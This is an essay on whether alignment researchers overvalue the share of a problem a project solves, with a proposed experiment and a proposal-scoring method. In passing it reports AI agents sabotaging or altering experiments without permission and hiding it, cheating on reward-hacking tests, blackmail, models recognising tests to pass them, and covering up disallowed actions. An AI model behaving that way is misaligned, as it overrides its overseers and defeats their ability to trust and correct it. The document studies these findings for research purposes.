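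Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations like those in the benchmark. Its misalignment rate on the benchmark fell from 22% to 15%. Examples that included better ethical reasoning brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. In the formula, the drop from 22% to 1% is a reduction inside the benchmark of about 95%. But training directly on situations like those in the benchmark did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, so the reduction outside was close to zero.

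Training on a different set of examples, in which the AI advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma, improved the benchmark score by the same amount with one twenty-eighth of the data. It also produced the best overall result on a broader audit. Two models could therefore have the same benchmark score even if only one had improved more widely. Released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on situations like those in the tests, but it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

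Opus 4.5 also fails outside the benchmark. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misconduct and found four, including covert sabotage and help with fraud. In one scenario, an AI research agent at a fictional laboratory has to run an experiment that it has already objected to. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, but told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19.

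The 40% for Opus 4.5 needs as much care as the 0%. Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario by searching for failures, especially in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its rates will tend to be high for those models. With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% is also wide, from about 22% to 61%. Neither percentage estimates how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Together they show that a model can score perfectly on one set of situations and still often take unauthorised actions in another.

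Newer benchmarks raise the same questions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, whose reward hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. One variant per scenario would give 125 runs, but 62.8% of 125 is not a whole number. Two variants would give 250 runs, with Astra cheating in 2 and Flash in 157. The 0.8% may therefore rest on only two failures, though this is a guess from the arithmetic.

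The difference between the two models is far too large to be chance. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives one reason to worry about a high score. But a low score does not show that a model will behave well on more dangerous tasks, because a model that behaves well when little is at stake may still cheat when it has more to gain.

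### A misleading measure and a biased reader

A reviewer can choose the wrong project because a result uses a misleading measure, or because proportion dominance affects how the reviewer judges the result. An invented example shows the difference.

A failure accounts for 40 points of risk, and Project B removes 5% of that, or 2.0 points. Suppose its team measures progress on a benchmark that covers 2.5 of the 40 points, and the project removes 80% of the risk there and none elsewhere. The team can truthfully report either 80%, as a share of the risk the benchmark covers, or 5%, as a share of all the risk from the failure. Project C removes 6% of the risk from the same failure, or 2.4 points, and its team reports 6%.

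A reviewer who takes the 80% as a share of the whole failure will think B removes 32 points and choose it. This reviewer has been misled but is not biased, and will switch to C after learning what the benchmark covers. Another reviewer may know that B removes 2.0 points and C removes 2.4, and still choose B because 80% feels like a greater achievement. This is the strong form of proportion dominance, and correcting the denominator will not change this reviewer's choice.

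The measure can also make the bias worse. Replacing a large problem with a small benchmark creates a small reference group and a high share, the conditions that favoured B's kind of project in the experiments. It also hides the absolute amount, which a careful reader might use to correct a first impression. Because percentages are easy to evaluate, a reviewer may remain impressed by the 80% even after learning that it applies only to a benchmark.

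None of the real cases is evidence that alignment researchers have the bias. Google and Anthropic published the figures that qualify their own results, and Delisle and Tan set out to correct a flawed measure.

If reviewers do have the bias, teams have a reason to report narrower denominators. Project C's team could build its own benchmark and replace its 6% with a much higher figure without reducing any more risk. A reviewer comparing the two projects would then see two high percentages and know even less about which one does more good.

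## Whether alignment researchers have this bias, and how to test for it

Whether alignment researchers have this bias is an open question. None of the experiments described so far tested them, or any other scientists, on choices in their own field. A long-running dispute about whether alignment researchers pick problems because they are easy provides some indirect evidence. But people can pick easy problems for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with the share of a problem that a project would solve.

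Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review twenty biases that might distort decisions by AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. They started from existing lists, including two from research on project management and organisational change, and dropped any bias for which they found weak evidence or no convincing example in AI safety. Proportion dominance is not among the twenty. The closest is scope neglect (also called scope insensitivity), which Roy-Stang and Davies illustrate with an experiment in which people would give about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000.

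Roy-Stang and Davies draw their evidence from other fields, such as forecasting, finance and medicine. They predict that the biases also affect AI safety, and suggest ways to test this for many of them. Scope insensitivity appears to be worse when a decision feels close to the person making it, so they propose asking people to imagine that a current decision is far in the past or future, or that somebody else is making it. If distance reduces the bias, a researcher choosing their own next project may neglect the size of the problem more than an outsider reviewing the same project.

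### The charge that the field works where progress is easy

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth says that most people in AI safety are searching under a streetlight, working on easy problems instead of ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He mostly takes this as given, linking to other essays for the arguments, and tries to explain why it happens. His essay therefore offers little evidence that the pattern exists.

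His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other. He produces a few small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Bob is visibly making progress on something, but it is very hard to measure how much his work improves humanity's chances. If this happens often enough, most people left in the field will be working on easy problems.

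Nobody in this story overvalues a percentage. Alice is right that she isn't making progress, and a funder who stopped paying her because she had produced nothing would have the facts right. Wentworth also accepts that, under this model, the easy problems could be the right ones to work on.

His second explanation concerns individual psychology. Carol also works on eliciting latent knowledge, and she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that some failures would never show up. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors. She sees nowhere to start, so she turns back to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards, for instance by saying that the easier version will still make useful progress at the margin.

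This is closer to a bias, but Carol turns away because she has no starting point. She would do so just as quickly whether the hard part accounted for all of the risk or a hundredth of it. Wentworth says he is speculating about other people's psychology. He also expects anyone who flinches to find a new justification whenever someone refutes the old one, so asking researchers for their reasons could never prove him wrong.

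Soares (2022) made a related complaint two years earlier in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He reviews current research proposals to explain why he thinks the field neglects one particular difficulty. He expects that once an AI system becomes generally capable, its abilities will extend to new situations much better than its alignment does, which could break safety properties that held until then. In his previous post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that almost nobody seemed to be working on the technical challenges he found most central, such as how to aim a system's optimisation at anything in particular. He called this a big reason for his pessimism, and said he did not think the problem was extraordinarily hard on a purely technical level.

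Much of this disagreement is about the size of problems. Suppose Soares thinks a failure accounts for 2 of the 100 points of total risk, while the team working on it thinks it accounts for 30. The team may be badly wrong, but it isn't showing proportion dominance, because it would drop the project if it accepted his estimate. A team with the bias would accept the estimate of 2 points and still prefer the project because it would remove 80% of them.

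### The case for tractable work

One reviewer of Wentworth's essay argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer added that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, but a few people do good work anyway. Alignment may therefore be no worse than normal. A second reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but thought that researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem.

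Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives a much more detailed defence. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. The company's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now chooses problems that it expects to matter for safety and measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal. The team considers a proxy task good enough if succeeding at it would make them believe they had come closer to that goal.

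The team reached this position partly through its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had compared designs by how closely they reproduced a model's activations. The scores improved, but the team could not work out how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would let anyone do. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that detectors built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

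DeepMind's team moved away from autoencoders even though they were reproducing a growing share of the activations, because the team could not tell from that share what it had gained. This does not fit a simple account in which researchers chase high percentages.

In its main example of useful work, the researchers also understood only a very small share of the model. Anthropic's tests had found a misalignment rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's activations associated with recognising a test, subtracted it, and saw a misalignment rate of about 8%. A reviewer who judged the project by the fraction of the model it explained would have given it almost no credit.

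Other reasons concern timing. Google DeepMind's team thinks that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive within two to five years, and it values work that pays off in that period because it most needs to influence the futures where this happens. It also believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. A researcher can reject either belief, but neither involves comparing a share with an amount.

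The team warns that proxy tasks can mislead researchers. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes out its intention to lie would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the task without achieving what they care about. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the stronger objection that the whole approach selects the wrong work. If interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, researchers will keep the ones that do, whether or not those methods help anyone understand a model.

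#### Which side would the bias favour?

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that a generation of AI safety researchers has a "marginalist mindset", and that whole areas of the field do not aspire to solve misalignment. The commenter later explained that the complaint was mainly about other parts of the field. Others replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal steps. One of them did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought these steps could still greatly reduce the risk.

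Proportion dominance could draw researchers to either small or large problems, depending on the whole they measure against. A project that removes 80% of a subproblem may remove only 2% of the whole alignment problem. People who measure against the subproblem would then be drawn to small problems they can finish, while people who measure against all of alignment may dismiss the same project and prefer grand schemes that promise to solve everything. The hypothesis that the bias leads researchers to small problems therefore also assumes that they use the subproblem as their reference group. Critics of marginal work may also have a sound reason for their view, if they believe that partial progress is worth little below some threshold.

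For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. There was no consensus, but reliance on overly theoretical arguments was among the most common themes. Nobody from MIRI, where Soares worked, was available, so the sample lacks the people most likely to agree with him.

Two of McLean's interviewees came close to defending the streetlight effect. They thought the field should concentrate on the possibility that human-level AI will grow out of today's language models, regardless of how likely this is, because researchers can study these models now and cannot study a system that nobody has invented. McLean compares this to watching out for an oncoming truck even though heart disease is statistically more likely to kill you. The interviewees' preference is deliberate and based on what researchers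 can study, not on the share of the problem solved.

### What data on the field can and cannot show

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected the titles and abstracts of 1,780 AI safety papers and 1,770 AI ethics papers, up to July 2025. The safety papers are mostly about anticipating and reducing risks from AI capabilities, while the ethics papers have dealt more with injustice and tangible harm. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. McLean's interviewees were most excited about mechanistic interpretability (working out the mechanisms inside a model), governance research and black-box evaluations (testing a model's behaviour without looking inside it).

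These findings describe what researchers do and what interests them. Judging whether the balance is wrong would also require estimates of how much risk each topic accounts for and how much another researcher could achieve there. Counts of research agendas have the same limitation, since four times as many agendas would be reasonable for a problem that was four times as promising.

The collection is a poor test of the streetlight charge in particular because of how it was assembled. It leaves out blog posts, including the essays by Soares and Wentworth, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that researchers often discuss their latest work in blog posts. It also contains only finished work, so it would include Bob's small results but not Alice's months on eliciting latent knowledge. Even if equal numbers of people had attempted easy and hard problems, a count of papers would make it look as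 if nearly everybody had chosen the easy ones.

Records of what people started would be more useful. A funder could compare all the applications it received with the projects it funded and the projects that led to a paper. If hard problems were common among the applications and rare among the papers, selection would explain much of the pattern. If they were already rare among the applications, researchers must be avoiding them before they apply, though the records would not show why.

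### Two readings of Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

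Someone who suspects a bias could say that the team moved from a very large problem, of which it had solved only a small share, to problems on which it could show results. In 2025, the team got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. A complete account proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text was tractable.

The other reading is that the team moved because the nearer work had become more valuable in absolute terms. Lindsey says that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Developers who rely on reading what a model writes may therefore catch less and need tools that examine its internal workings. Claude and other AI systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to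 cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. They used this method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the descriptions can be wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the first copy can invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for, and Lindsey does not consider such methods reliable enough to be the main defence.

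Two recent findings bear on how remote the old goal really was. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, re-examined a type of image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer had made sense to researchers. After some ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at language models and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The first figure covers the neurons in one layer and the second covers a sample of cases, so neither is the share of a model that anyone has explained. If the findings hold up more widely, a full explanation may be more tractable than the field had come to believe, and shifting away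 from it gives up more. But the findings appeared in October and November 2026, when Anthropic's shift was already well under way, so the team's not acting on them is hardly evidence of bias.

The second reading seems more likely, because Lindsey's reasons are specific and concern problems that Anthropic already has, but they don't rule out the first. In the charity experiments, people who favoured the higher share also explained their choice by its impact, and seem to have meant it. It would help to have estimates the team recorded before the decision of how much risk each line of work would remove. If those estimates favoured the nearer work, we wouldn't need the bias to explain the choice, unless the share had already influenced the estimates.

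### Other explanations for choosing small problems

At least four other explanations could produce the choices that critics complain about.

The *streetlight effect* depends on how easily researchers can get information, and the model by Hoelzemann and colleagues shows that it can occur even when researchers judge value correctly. In alignment, it would appear as a preference for problems with quick and clear feedback, regardless of what share of a problem a project would solve.

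A *preference for finishing* is a preference for solving a problem completely. It overlaps with proportion dominance, since a finished problem has a share solved of 100%, but someone who only likes finishing would see little difference between solving 5% of a problem and solving 80%. This preference cannot fully explain the ratings from Erlandsson's participants, who, when rating projects separately, gave better ratings to the one that would treat a higher share, even when neither would treat everyone. Researchers may be different, because they spend years on a project and have to live with whatever they leave unsolved.

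*Publication incentives* affect even researchers who judge every project correctly. A researcher may believe that Project B would remove more risk than Project A and still choose A because it will lead to a paper before their contract ends. The same goes for popularity. Roy-Stang and Davies warn that people and organisations may invest in areas that others already favour without checking how important those areas are.

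*Risk aversion* is a preference for a guaranteed result over a gamble with the same average result. A project that will surely remove 2 points of risk has the same expected contribution as one with a 20% chance of removing 10. Many people would choose the first, and small problems often offer that kind of certainty. This preference may be sensible for a researcher with one career. A funder with a hundred grants has much less reason for it, because its successes and failures partly average out.

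If reviewers really think that 80% of a small problem is worth more than 5% of a large one, correcting their arithmetic might help, but a longer contract would not. The reverse holds if they already judge value correctly and are responding to the job market.

### A test that separates the explanations

The central comparison should change the denominator and nothing else. Each researcher reads a one-page proposal for a project to stop AI agents from sabotaging their users' work. In every version, an independent panel estimates that the project will remove 2.0 of the 100 points of total risk, after allowing for the chance of failure and any benefit to later research. The versions then differ in one sentence:

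- Half of the readers learn that this is 80% of the 2.5 points of risk from sabotage in long coding tasks.
- The other half learn that this is 5% of the 40 points of risk from sabotage by AI agents in general.

Both sentences can be true of the same project, because the first sentence's denominator is part of the second's. A reader who cares only about the project's absolute contribution has no reason to rate the two versions differently.

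The experimenter then crosses this with ease of feedback. In half of the copies of each version, an automatic test will tell the team within two weeks whether its approach is working. In the other half, the team will find out when the project ends, after 18 months. The cost, the length of the project and the panel's estimate stay the same. This gives four versions in all, and each explanation predicts something different:

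| Explanation | 80% instead of 5% | Quick instead of slow feedback | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion dominance | Higher ratings | No difference | The preference persists when readers rate only how much risk the project removes |
| Streetlight effect | No difference | Higher ratings | The preference shrinks if slow projects report interim results |
| Preference for finishing | Little difference | No difference | Ratings jump when the project would solve 100% of the stated problem |
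| Publication incentives | Little difference in judgements of value | Little difference in judgements of value | Readers want to work on a different project from the one they would fund, unless neither can lead to a paper |
| Risk aversion | No difference | Little difference | Readers prefer a certain 2 points to a 20% chance of 10 |

More than one explanation may be right. If so, the size of each difference matters more than whether it exists.

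Readers should answer three questions about each proposal: how much it would reduce risk, whether somebody should fund it, and whether they would want to work on it. Afterwards they should state how likely they think it is to succeed and how much they trust the panel. Someone who reads "80%" may conclude that the team has a good method, ignore the panel and expect the project to remove more than 2 points. Such a reader has misjudged the evidence or has a view of their own, and may not be giving weight to the share itself. The last two answers help the experimenter identify these readers and compare the results with and without them.

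The effect could also run in the opposite direction, as it did in the reversed replications of the first refugee-camp study. A 40-point risk from sabotage may sound more serious than a 2.5-point risk, which would raise ratings of the version with the lower share. The analysis should therefore allow for a difference in either direction. A fifth version with no percentage would show whether the 80% raises ratings or the 5% lowers them.

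#### From the weak form to the strong form

Since both versions describe the same contribution, this part of the test can detect only the weak form. A second part should use the two invented projects described at the start. Project A removes 1.6 points, which is 80% of a small failure, and project B removes 2.0 points, which is 5% of a large one. One group rates A, another rates B, a third rates both side by side, and a fourth chooses between them.

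Even unbiased researchers will sometimes pick A by mistake or for other reasons, so the forced choice needs a comparison group that sees the 1.6 and 2.0 points but no percentages. If 10% of that group picks A, compared with 30% of the group that sees the percentages, then the percentages changed the decision of about one researcher in five. That would matter to a funding panel even though most researchers chose B.

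### How many researchers the test needs

The number depends on the *standardised effect* *d*, which is the difference between the average ratings of two groups divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists), the number of people in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

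An exact calculation adds one or two people to each group:

| Effect | *d* | Researchers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 394 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 64 |
| Large | 0.8 | 26 |
| Like Erlandsson's weak form | 1.0 to 1.4 | 17 to 10 |

The last row assumes that Erlandsson's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 to 35 points, in which case the 35-point gap in separate ratings corresponds to a *d* between 1.0 and 1.4. Researchers may be used to questioning percentages, so it would be safer to plan for a medium effect. The forced choice needs a similar number of people, about 62 in each group to detect a difference between 10% and 30%.

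To detect a medium effect, the study would need 64 researchers to read a version with 80% and 64 to read a version with 5%. The same 128 people are enough to measure the average effect of feedback as well, with 32 in each of the four combinations of denominator and feedback. Testing whether one effect depends on the other would take far more people, about 500 if the denominator made a difference of half a standard deviation when feedback was slow and none when it was quick.

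That would be a large part of a small field, and having each researcher rate several proposals would require fewer people. Suppose everyone reads eight different proposals, two for each combination, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3. If the effects are about equally strong in everybody, 46 researchers are enough to detect the same change, because each person serves as their own comparison. But by the third or fourth proposal, readers can compare its numbers with those in earlier ones, which makes the task more like joint evaluation. The experimenter should therefore also analyse each person's first rating separately, though 46 people would be enough to detect only a large effect this way.

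If two groups of 64 gave identical average ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would run from about −0.35 to 0.35 standard deviations. That would rule out a medium effect but not a small one. Testing whether the bias is stronger in this field than elsewhere would require a second sample, for instance of machine-learning researchers who don't work on alignment.

### What a survey of researchers would miss

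A test like this measures people who are in the field now. If Wentworth's selection model is right, the field could be full of people working on easy problems even though none of them gives any weight to the share solved. To test the model, someone would have to get a group of newcomers to write down which problems they consider most important and which one they plan to work on, then check two years later who is still in the field and what they are working on. Selection would be a good explanation if people who began with the hard problems left or switched more often than the others, without changing their minds about what matters.

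Language models now help researchers choose experiments, so they should be tested for the bias too. A model can rate thousands of versions of a proposal in an afternoon, but repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to independent reviewers, and other models or wordings may give different results. The model may also recognise the experiment, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its alignment tests, and fit its ratings to what the experimenter seems to want. A better method would be to slip the proposals into a batch of ordinary ones that the model is already reviewing, changing only the denominator between runs.

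## How to compare research proposals by their absolute contribution

A panel can compare research proposals by their absolute contribution in seven steps:

1. **State one whole problem** that covers every proposal, and a unit for measuring it.
2. **Estimate the size of each subproblem** within that whole, as a range.
3. **Estimate the share solved and the chance of success** for each project.
4. **Multiply these figures and divide by the cost.**
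5. **Show the proposals side by side** and ask reviewers to choose between them as well as rate them.
6. **Redraw each denominator** and see whether the ranking changes.
7. **Record what each project would leave unsolved.**

Steps 2 to 4 extend the earlier formula to projects that may fail and that cost different amounts:

expected contribution per dollar = size of the subproblem × share solved × chance of success ÷ cost

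Unlike the 80,000 Hours framework, this formula has no separate factor for neglectedness. The panel estimates what one particular project would achieve, so a bonus for working on a neglected problem would count the same advantage twice.

The evidence for these steps comes mostly from studies of government officials, cancer researchers and students. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, or any single step, on people who review alignment proposals.

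### Three invented proposals

Suppose a panel has three proposals and sets the total risk from misaligned AI at 100 points:

- The *detector* would catch AI agents that falsify the results of software tests.
- The *transfer study* would look for training methods whose good effects carry over to situations unlike those in training.
- The *last exit* project would close the only known route by which an AI system could still copy itself out of its developer's computers. The developer has already closed three others.

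| Proposal | Size of the failure | Share solved | Chance of success | Cost | Points removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1.5 points (1 to 2) | 80% | 75% | $1 million | 0.9 |
| Transfer study | 18 points on average (2 to 50) | 10% | 60% | $1 million | 1.1 |
| Last exit | 5 points (4 to 6) | 75% | 80% | $2 million | 1.5 |

A reviewer who looked only at the share solved would put the detector first. It comes last once the panel includes the other figures.

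### Step 1: one whole problem and one unit

The statement of the whole problem should specify a time period and define the harm. A flaw in today's coding agents might account for much of the risk over the next two years but very little of it over the next twenty.

Medical researchers already compare some research options in a common unit. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* compares ways of recruiting people to clinical trials by how many extra recruits further research could bring per 1,000 participants. It encourages more research on a recruitment strategy if the figure is at least 4.71, the median for all the strategies. But a cut-off at the median selects half the strategies, however good or bad they are overall.

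Comparisons of AI safety topics often have no such unit. In a post for the Pragmatic AI Safety series, the researcher Dan Hendrycks rates the importance of each topic with one to three dots. Honest AI, adversarial robustness and automated moral philosophy all get three, so a reader cannot tell whether one matters ten times as much as another.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate topics from a list of 105. The experts rated each topic's importance by how strongly they agreed that solving its core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of damage. An expert could therefore give the highest rating both to a topic that would prevent 200 deaths and to one that would prevent human extinction.

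For tractability, the experts rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this wording disadvantages slow or expensive research. Eliciting latent knowledge, for example, scored 4.25 out of 5 for importance but 3.25 for tractability. The wording could also introduce proportion dominance, because an expert may not consider solving a twentieth of a very large problem "significant".

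This step fails when each team chooses its own denominator to make its project look better. The panel should write its list of subproblems before it reads the proposals, and then place each proposal on the list. It can also add up the teams' figures. If four teams say that the failures they address account for 40, 35, 30 and 25 points, the total is 130, which exceeds 100, so some of the figures overlap or are exaggerated. Overlap is legitimate when a catastrophe requires two failures at once, but the panel must not count that risk twice when it adds up the projects' contributions.

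### Step 2: the size of each subproblem

The panel may do best to spend more time on the size of each problem than on any other figure. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that problems seldom differ by more than a factor of 100 in how easily extra resources solve them, whereas the scale ratings on the 80,000 Hours website span eight orders of magnitude. Those ratings cover global problems such as disease, and parts of the alignment problem probably differ less in size, but a 25-fold difference is enough to decide the outcome here.

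The panel's best guess is that the failure behind the transfer study accounts for 10 points, but it gives a 25% chance that the true figure is 2 and a 25% chance that it is 50. On the best guess alone, the study would remove 10 × 10% × 60% = 0.6 points, less than the detector's 0.9. But the average over the three possibilities is 18 points, because 50 is much further above 10 than 2 is below it. With that average, the study would remove 1.08 points and rank above the detector.

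The reversal depends on the 50-point estimate being credible. The transfer study beats the detector only if the failure it targets accounts for more than 15 points, which has a 25% chance on these estimates. If the panel cut the chance of 50 points from 25% to below about 18%, and raised the other two in proportion, the detector would lead again. Reviewers should ask what evidence supports the highest estimate in a range, especially when the applicants supplied that estimate.

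If the panel could learn the true size before choosing between these two projects, it would fund the detector if the size was 2 or 10 and the transfer study if it was 50. The expected result would rise from 1.08 points to about 1.43. At the transfer study's rate, that gain is worth about $320,000, so a small preliminary study to estimate the size could easily be worth its cost.

Giving a range also protects against false precision. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the top topic was forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, which scored 21.25. Three experts had rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the four had rated it a single point lower, it would have scored 20.00 and ranked third, behind topics that scored 20.22 and 20.19. The survey team asks readers to treat the results as directional, but reporting them to two decimal places makes them look more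 precise than that.

If we count only the uncertainty about size, the three invented proposals range from 0.6 to 1.2 points per $1 million for the detector, 0.1 to 3.0 for the transfer study and 1.2 to 1.8 for the last exit. A panel that saw these ranges would know that the last exit is a fairly safe choice and that the order of the other two depends on a guess.

### Step 3: the share solved and the chance of success

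The share solved has to be a share of the risk, which may differ from the share of the work. In the last exit project, for example, an AI system needs only one open route to copy itself out, so closing the first three has removed almost none of the 5 points. A reviewer who assumed that each route carried a quarter of the risk would credit the project with only 1.25 points if it succeeds. That works out at 0.5 points per $1 million, which would rank the project last.

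Closing the fourth route removes all 5 points if no other route is open, and otherwise removes nothing. The panel thinks there is a 75% chance that no other route exists, so it enters an expected share of 75%. Here, a threshold justifies choosing the neat project that completes the fix. The project ranks above the transfer study as long as the chance that no other route exists is above 54%, so the panel should ask how thoroughly anyone has searched for other routes.

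Even specialists find it difficult to judge a proposal's chance of success. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which 25 human experts and an AI system read pairs of research ideas and predicted which would score better on a set of benchmarks. In natural-language processing, the AI system was right 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a large margin. The experts were therefore wrong more than a third of the time, while random guessing would be wrong half the time.

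More recently, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results to train small models for the same task. A panel could use such a model to check its own judgment of whether a method will work. The panel would still have to estimate the size of the problem on its own, because a prediction about benchmark scores does not show how much risk a project would remove.

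Reviewers may also let one estimate influence another. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 people working in American local government pairs of invented programmes and asked which, if any, they would recommend. The researchers gave 15 details about each programme, all varied at random. Participants judged the research behind a programme more trustworthy when the programme had a large effect than when it had none, by about a third of a standard deviation. Similarly, a claim to remove 80% of a failure could make a team look more likely to succeed. The panel can guard against this by asking one group of reviewers to estimate the share solved, and another group, who have not seen that figure, to estimate the chance of success.

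Participants were only 2.2 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme backed by a randomised experiment than one backed by a focus group, a difference that could be chance. A note that an estimate rests on weak evidence may therefore have little effect on a panel, so it is safer to widen the estimate's range.

### Step 4: multiplying and dividing by cost

The best evidence that this step helps is Toma and Bell's *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact* (2024). The 2022 working paper on the same research describes an experiment with 191 US federal employees whose jobs involve evidence about programmes. Each employee read descriptions of six invented programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would still be worth funding.

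The descriptions stated how many people a programme would reach, what it would change and how long the effect would last. Multiplying these figures gives a single measure of impact. For example, a programme might reach a million people and raise the share who click on an advert by 10 percentage points. If 1 in 100 of the extra clickers then join a health group for a year, the programme's impact is 1,000 person-years.

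A 1% increase in a programme's impact raised the officials' valuations by 0.33%. The increase would have been 1% if they had valued programmes in proportion to impact. At the 0.33% rate, they would value a programme with a thousand times the impact only about ten times as much.

In some rounds, the officials saw an "impact calculator", which showed the yearly cost per person affected next to each possible price. It used only numbers already on the page, yet it raised the figure from 0.33 to 0.53. At 0.53, a thousandfold increase in impact would raise a valuation about fortyfold. This supports the view that part of the problem is difficult arithmetic, which a panel can do for its reviewers.

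Officials who had already used an aid were no more sensitive to impact when they later judged a programme without one, so a panel needs to see the calculated figure every time. Most people may also fail to notice the problem. According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, members of the public in a parallel experiment typically predicted that a tenfold increase in impact would raise other people's valuations tenfold.

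Only 13% of the invited officials took part, many of them recruited through their agencies' evidence teams, and their choices were hypothetical. The descriptions also did not make officials choose between a larger share and a larger amount, so although the experiment shows that officials neglect scale and that a calculation helps, it does not test proportion dominance directly.

#### A trial with real proposals

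Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tried something similar on real decisions. SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials, has a committee that chooses which proposals to send on for funding. Its members scored nine proposals from 1 (best) to 5, then saw an estimate of each trial's value to future patients and the health system, and scored them again.

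The scores changed for eight of the nine proposals, and the ranking changed too. But no proposal moved between approval and rejection, and the changes did not correspond to the estimates. The proposed trial with by far the highest estimated value, $16.4 billion, scored a poor 4.00 both times. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the scores would have changed on a second review without the estimates. This result suggests that showing reviewers an estimate does not ensure that they use it. A panel could ask anyone who departs from the calculated ranking to give a reason.

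Some researchers complained that the estimates were unfair to trials for uncommon cancers. Carlson and colleagues responded by adding the value per patient, which leaves out the size of the problem. By that measure, one breast cancer trial was worth more than five times as much as a bladder cancer trial. Their total values were about the same, at $2.4 billion each, because the bladder cancer trial concerned more than six times as many new patients a year. An alignment panel is likely to hear the same complaint from teams working on small failures, and using a figure that leaves out size would undo the first two steps.

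Dividing contribution by cost has a weakness, because a panel usually cannot fund half a project. With $1 million, the panel cannot afford the last exit and should choose the transfer study. With $2 million, it can remove an expected 3.0 points by funding the last exit or about 2.0 by funding the other two projects. It should therefore compare the sets of projects that fit its budget instead of funding projects in order of contribution per dollar.

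### Step 5: choosing side by side

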